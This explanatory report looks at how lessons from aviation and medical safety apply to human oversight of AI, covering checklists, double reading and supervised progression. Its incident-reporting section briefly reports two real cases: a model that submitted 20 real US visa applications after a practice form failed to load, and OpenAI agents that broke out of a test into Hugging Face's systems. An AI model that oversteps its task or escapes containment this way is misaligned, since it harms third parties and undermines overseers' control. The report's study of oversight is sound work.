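After the crash, Uber returned to two operators and installed cameras that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It limited time in that seat to four hours per shift and hired someone with long experience in aviation safety to run operational safety. These changes seem sensible, but Uber made them together and resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, so nobody can tell how much each helped.

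Uber also reduced its reliance on the operator as the last safeguard. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked ideally, that system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Uber later fixed the interference and left the Volvo system on. When there are only two seconds to react, a second automated system with a simple task may be a more effective safeguard than a person.

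### How AI systems differ from aircraft

Airliners change slowly, and their pilots are licensed. Some AI systems come close to these conditions, but others do not, especially agents that people can ask to do almost anything.

| Practice | What it needs | Software that marks aneurysms | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification for one type | A system that changes slowly | Workable, with a new test after major updates | May be out of date within months |
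| Tests with failures | Known failures and correct responses | Workable for false marks and missed aneurysms | Covers only failures someone has thought of |
| Separate roles | Two people who can both follow the work | Two readers, at a higher cost | Hard to do live, because the agent works too fast |
| Practice without the machine | A person who can do the whole task | Workable | Gives up much of the time the agent saves |
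| Confidential reporting | Users who recognise failures and a trusted body to collect reports | Workable through hospitals | Users share no profession or employer |

The share of working time that qualification takes up depends on how long each system stays in use. Four weeks of training is short for an aircraft that a pilot will fly for ten years. If a developer replaces its model every four months, an overseer who took a four-week course on each version would spend almost a quarter of their time in training. It would make more sense to teach what successive models have in common and then give a short test on each new version.

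Open-ended tasks are a harder problem. The 747-400 has a fixed list of modes, and most of the pilots still overlooked or misunderstood one of them. A general-purpose agent has no such list, so although the people who check its work can practise on ignored refunds and label leakage, its next serious mistake may be of a kind that no course covers.

A licence also protects its holder. A captain who considers an aircraft unsafe can refuse to fly, and the law supports that decision. An employee given 20 minutes to check 82 grades has no comparable right to object that the time is too short. Requiring overseers to have more expertise would not give them that right.

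Many AI overseers have more time to think than pilots do. A doctor can take another minute over a discharge summary, and a company can hold back a billing program until someone has tested how it handles a refund. Pilots and the operators of self-driving cars have to decide while the vehicle is moving. Where work can wait, an organisation should use the time for careful checks instead of copying the live monitoring that aviation uses because it has no alternative.

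### Testing on simulated cases

Someone might argue that AI needs fewer of these practices because developers can test it on far more cases than any pilot will face. If a system handles 30,000 independent simulated cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 10,000 cases of that kind. A pilot who faced 20 simulated failures a year would need 1,500 years to face 30,000.

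This is an advantage, and for narrow tasks it may justify less human checking. But the calculation applies only to cases like those in the simulation. The Tempe software could not predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might intend to cross the road. Simulations with pedestrians only at crosswalks would not have revealed this flaw, however many were run.

Other people at Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalk. The company's training course prepared operators for it, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. An engineer who had asked the operators what they saw on the road could have written the missing test. After the crash, Uber changed the software and simulated the same situation. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

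Extensive testing removes the common faults and leaves overseers to detect rare ones that the tests did not include. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. Developers should therefore use their simulated cases to test the overseers as well as the system.

### European rules for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025, partly to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The rules set general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation.

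In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people (level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (level 2) and advanced automation that operates with little or no human intervention (level 3). The agency extended its draft guidance to level 3 in June. It accepts that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, how an operator will detect drift, and what expertise the authorities themselves need.

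One of EASA's principles is that a software tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. This is reasonable if the verification is real. But an engineer who reads a plausible compliance report and finds nothing odd has not independently verified it, just as the programmers who reran the supplied tests had not verified their code. A company that wants the exemption should have to show how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

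The EU has meanwhile changed its AI rules through the digital omnibus, which the EU Council finally approved in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The original proposal also included minor changes to the aviation regulation so that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would apply consistently in aviation, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

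### Reporting AI incidents

AI has no close equivalent of aviation's reporting system, though governments have started to build parts of one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department did not process any of them.

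A White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. But at the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

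Existing laws leave gaps in how AI incidents are reported and investigated. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* examines the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. In aviation, an independent body such as the NTSB would normally investigate a serious accident and publish its findings.

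The Hugging Face incident also shows why sharing reports is useful. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that soon after the incident became public, developers identified similar incidents that were previously undiscovered or undisclosed. The engineers presumably had the skills to find them but hadn't known what to look for. TWA's pilots could likewise have learned what to look for from United's warning.

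Matias and Zhang argue that reporting by the leading developers will not be enough, because people can run freely available models on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor them. They want independent reporting that covers these models and the agents built on them. An independent body could also accept reports from users and employees, who may notice failures that a company has missed or does not want to disclose.

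Anyone can submit a case to the public AI Incident Database, which had numbered almost 1,700 incidents by September 2026. Its entries vary widely. Incident 1697 concerns a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The reader may have worked as its makers intended, so analysts can learn little from the case about detecting faulty systems. To learn from such a collection the way airlines learn from their own, analysts would have to separate misuse from malfunction and record which version of the system failed, who noticed the failure and how.

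## Practices from medicine and how far they carry over

Medicine has developed some safety practices of its own and borrowed others from aviation. The best-known borrowed practice is the surgical checklist, which draws heavily on the lists pilots read aloud before take-off. Two large studies of the checklist reached very different results, which matters to anyone who wants to copy a practice into AI oversight.

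### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, team members introduce themselves, confirm which operation they are about to do, and count the sponges afterwards.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths fell by almost half when eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Thousands of hospitals then adopted it. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals.

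| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| How it arrived | A local leader at each hospital, training and a visit from the researchers | The province made hospitals publish how often they used it |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

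Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. The Ontario study was easily large enough to detect a halving of deaths, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 20% unlikely.

The checklist's effect may have been smaller than it appeared. Staff at the eight hospitals knew that researchers were studying them, which can improve performance by itself. At one hospital, 94% of patients were already receiving all six measured safety steps before the checklist was introduced, and this figure did not change. Its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain the drop, but so could something unrelated to the checklist.

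Alternatively, Ontario's hospitals may have adopted the checklist without the teamwork. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it in 39% of operations.

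A rough calculation shows how much poor use could explain. Suppose the checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the eight hospitals, but only when a team uses it properly. If Ontario's teams used it properly in 39% of operations, deaths would have fallen by 0.39 × 47%, or about 18%, which is just within the study's margin of error. Urbach and colleagues measured a fall of about 8%, which would imply proper use in fewer than one operation in five.

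*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) contains a debate on this between leading researchers from both studies. Haynes and Gawande objected that the Ontario study began counting only three months after the checklist arrived and included many minor day operations. The day operations explain little, because deaths among inpatients also fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%. Haynes and Gawande had better evidence from South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training. Urbach and Dimick replied that deaths did not fall across the state as a whole, and that hospitals that complete a voluntary programme differ from those that don't.

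Training does not guarantee a result either. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational programme or special intervention. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme that used team training and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery halved in that programme, but deaths did not fall. The checklist probably helps less than the first study suggested, and helps most where teams use it as a reason to talk to each other.

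Organisations that use AI can easily repeat Ontario's experience. If a hospital requires doctors to tick a box confirming that they have checked an AI-written discharge summary, it will soon be able to report that nearly all summaries are checked, whether or not the checks catch errors. A more useful checklist would name the errors that doctors tend to overlook, such as wrongly expanded abbreviations, and ask doctors to look for each one by comparing the summary with the original note, though a checklist, like a warning, helps only people who already know enough to use it.

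### Double reading and shared errors

European breast screening programmes normally have two people read each mammogram. If each misses 20% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same cancers, both will miss 20%, and the second reader adds nothing. In general, when each reader misses a share m, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

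Here ρ is the correlation between the two readers' misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 20% and ρ = 0.5, both readers miss the same 12% of cases.

In practice, readers share many of their errors. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either another radiologist or an AI system. The second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (62%), but only 13 of the 316 that the first reader had found (4%). If their misses had been unrelated to the first reader's, both figures would have been about 12%. These counts give a correlation of about 0.6 between the first and second readers' misses.

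Some cancers are hard for anyone to see, so readers would make some of the same errors even if they never communicated. These second readers could also see the first reader's marks, so an unmarked breast may have reassured them. The study cannot separate the two causes, but a screening programme can remove the second cause by hiding the first reader's opinion. European guidance used to recommend this, but a later version kept the recommendation only for research, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*.

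A second reader who checks mammograms without seeing the first reader's opinion finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms, and second readers found another 82. To find those 82, the second readers recalled 612 more women for further tests. About one in seven of these women had cancer, compared with one in five of those recalled by the first readers.

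When two readers disagree about a mammogram, many screening programmes have a third person or a pair of readers decide, which is called arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues tested arbitration with AI replacing one of the two original readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026). They used past mammograms from about 45,600 women in London, whose later diagnoses they knew, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs.

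Before arbitration, the human reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the women whose cancer appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. Arbitration reduced these figures to 9% and 6%, removing most of the AI's extra early warnings.

The arbitrators were still right far more often than wrong. Of the women whom the human reader or the AI had flagged, they decided not to recall about 3,900 who were healthy and about 117 who had cancer. Some of those cancers were diagnosed up to three years later and may have been practically invisible at the time of arbitration.

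Readers seem to treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected 19% of first-reader errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI, and 14% when they did not. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a radiologist. The Greek teachers, by contrast, were more reluctant to correct a harsh mark from an AI. But the radiologists' suspicion also led to errors, because all 13 of the correct findings they dismissed had come from the AI.

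Double reading requires two people who judge independently, enough time for both, and someone with the authority to settle disagreements. Software companies often have a second programmer review code, but two programmers who read the same code and see the same passing tests are likely to make the same errors. Two recruiters who see a hiring tool's score before reading an application are not independent either, though an employer could easily fix this by hiding the score from one of them. Using a second AI system as the other reader saves time, but two language models' errors can be as closely correlated as these radiologists' errors.

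### What the Swedish screening trial measured

The strongest evidence that AI can improve screening comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned each woman to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

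Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups had 98.5% of healthy women correctly cleared. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal result and the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI was not much worse, and it did. Earlier results showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

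This is a very good result for a screening programme that is short of radiologists. It also shows that a second human reader is not always worth keeping, since most women in the AI group must have had only one human reader. The trial used one AI system in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so a programme with beginners might do worse.

However, the trial measured how well radiologists and AI did together, and we can't tell from that how well the radiologists caught the AI's errors. Of the 420 cancers in the AI group, screening found 338. The table shows two hypothetical ways to reach 338.

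| | Radiologists who follow the AI | Radiologists who check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI marked | 338 | 300 |
| Marked cancers that radiologists accepted | 338 | 290 |
| Cancers the AI missed | 82 | 120 |
| Missed cancers that radiologists found | 0 | 48 |
| Total found | 338 | 338 |

In the first column the radiologists catch none of the AI's misses, and in the second they catch 40%. The difference would become important if the AI got worse, for instance after a change of scanner, because radiologists who merely followed it would get worse too. To find out which column is closer to the truth, a hospital would have to record radiologists' judgments before they see the AI's marks, or test them with planted errors.

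### Supervised progression

Doctors in training earn independence in stages. A new surgeon first assists, then operates with a supervisor in the room, and later with one on call. The supervisor decides when the trainee is ready for the next stage.

Utah is trying something similar with an AI system. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

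Starting with acne creams is sensible, because most mistakes will do little harm. But the stages depend on the number of patients, and reviewing 100 patients reveals only common faults. If the software made a serious mistake with 1% of patients, the chance of at least one such mistake among the first 100 would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the reviewing physician noticed only half of such mistakes, the chance of noticing any would fall to 39%. A mistake that affected one patient in 500, such as confusing a rare rash with acne, would probably not occur until after the closest review had ended.

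An earlier pilot in Utah shows how hard the results of such reviews are to interpret. Software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

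If every disagreement was an error by the software, about 65 of every 1,000 patients would wrongly get a renewal without review (0.72 × 0.09). But physicians often disagree with each other about such decisions, so the true number could be much lower. It could also be higher, because the reviewing physicians may have deferred to the software (automation bias). Those physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review.

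Past progress is also a better guide to a trainee's future performance than to a model's. Someone who has treated 100 patients with acne has usually learned when to ask for help and does not change abruptly, whereas a model can change completely with an update. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, cites a breast-screening product whose recall rate changed substantially after an update, so that its users had to reset the threshold. After a change like that, the count of supervised patients should start again.

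Supervised progression works best when errors are discovered quickly and the supervisor can return the system to an earlier stage. A shop could use it for software that grants refunds, since customers complain about wrong refusals and accountants can find wrong payments. It works poorly for hiring tools, because an employer rarely discovers that a rejected applicant would have been excellent. For a general-purpose agent, a company would have to approve each kind of task separately, because a good record with website text is little evidence of how the agent will perform on payment software.

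### Case conferences on errors

Hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors present cases that went badly and discuss why. If a doctor made a mistake, colleagues can ask what the doctor saw and thought. A model's explanation of its own mistake is much less useful, because it may sound plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

Doctors can still learn which errors a model makes and why people fail to catch them. After their experiment, Sossavi and colleagues had two radiologists examine all 304 of the AI's false marks. About two-thirds were on tiny calcium deposits or areas of denser tissue. In 23 cases (8%), the radiologists could see nothing that might have caused the false mark.

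The review is more useful when combined with the second readers' rejection rates, which were 63% for false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits and 46% for those on tiny deposits, but only 21% for those on harmless lumps. A hospital with these results should spend its teaching time on the lumps, although the AI marked them less often. The 23 unexplained marks are for the developer to investigate.

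Conferences should also look at some successes. In the London study, arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong place. Anyone who counted recalls would have credited the AI with finding these 36 cancers and blamed the arbitrators for dismissing marks that were in the wrong place.

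Brady and colleagues recommend judging an error by how often it occurs, how likely people are to notice it, how likely they are to correct it and how much harm it does. A conference could use this to decide what to discuss first. The number of errors that reach patients is roughly:

errors made × (1 − share noticed × share of noticed errors corrected)

Suppose that in 1,000 summaries a model invents ten symptoms and misstates two doses, and that doctors notice 95% of the invented symptoms and 25% of the wrong doses. If they correct everything they notice, an average of 0.5 invented symptoms and 1.5 wrong doses reach patients. Wrong doses are therefore the more urgent problem, even though the model makes fewer of them, and they are also more dangerous.

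The hardest requirement to meet is knowing the outcome. According to estimates cited by ecancer, 20% to 30% of interval cancers were visible on the previous mammogram. If so, about 16 to 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the Swedish trial's AI group would have been worth discussing, but nobody could have identified them until the women fell ill or had another test. Hindsight also makes an error look more obvious than it was, so reviewers should first see the case mixed with normal ones.

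Software companies already hold similar reviews after breakdowns, with the advantage that engineers can often reproduce the fault by rerunning the program. Schools and employers usually lack both data on outcomes and the habit of holding such reviews. A hospital, school or employer that buys its AI also needs the developer's help to repair the model. Brady and colleagues want developers to name a person to whom users can report unexpected errors.

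### Who is qualified to oversee a clinical AI

Before a doctor can work in a hospital, the hospital checks their licence, training and record, and decides which procedures they may perform. This is called credentialing. A surgeon allowed to remove an appendix is not automatically allowed to operate on a heart. A hospital could treat overseeing an AI system as another procedure that needs permission.

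The five radiology societies want radiologists and other users to learn how AI works, where its limits are and what risks it brings. They also recommend that a hospital test a product on its own patients before using it, and sort the product's false alarms and misses into types so that radiologists know what to expect. That would give users some familiarity with the system from the first day. The testing requires people who can design the test as well as people who can read the scans, so a radiologist's licence alone does not qualify someone to do all of it.

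Credentialing would also have to include people who are not officially overseers. Brady and colleagues point out that many products send their results straight to the hospital's image archive, where the doctor who ordered the scan can see them. That doctor may know nothing about the product's accuracy and could act on a false mark before a radiologist checks it. A hospital can either train these doctors or hide the results from them until the radiologist has finished.

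It is less clear what an examination for clinical overseers should require. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers mostly measured short-term task performance and seldom tested accountability arrangements. Of the 57 studies that measured trust in AI, 41 relied at least partly on self-reports. Self-reported trust is a poor basis for choosing overseers, so the examination should test whether candidates can find planted errors, as for other overseers and auditors.

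Credentials also need renewing, and the usual rules may not fit work with AI. In the United States, radiologists who read mammograms have to interpret at least 960 every two years. If a radiologist normally reads 1,500 in that time and AI cuts this by 44%, their total falls to 840, below the minimum. Even a radiologist who meets the minimum may get less practice from each reading if the AI has already marked every suspicious spot. Given the Polish colonoscopy results, a hospital might reasonably require radiologists to do some readings without AI.

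Few other sectors could copy this system quickly. Accountants and engineers have licences that show they know their subject, and their professional bodies could add a test on catching AI errors. Recruiters and content moderators usually have no licence to which such a test could be added. A credential also wouldn't give them the time to check the software's advice or the authority to reject it, which they often lack.
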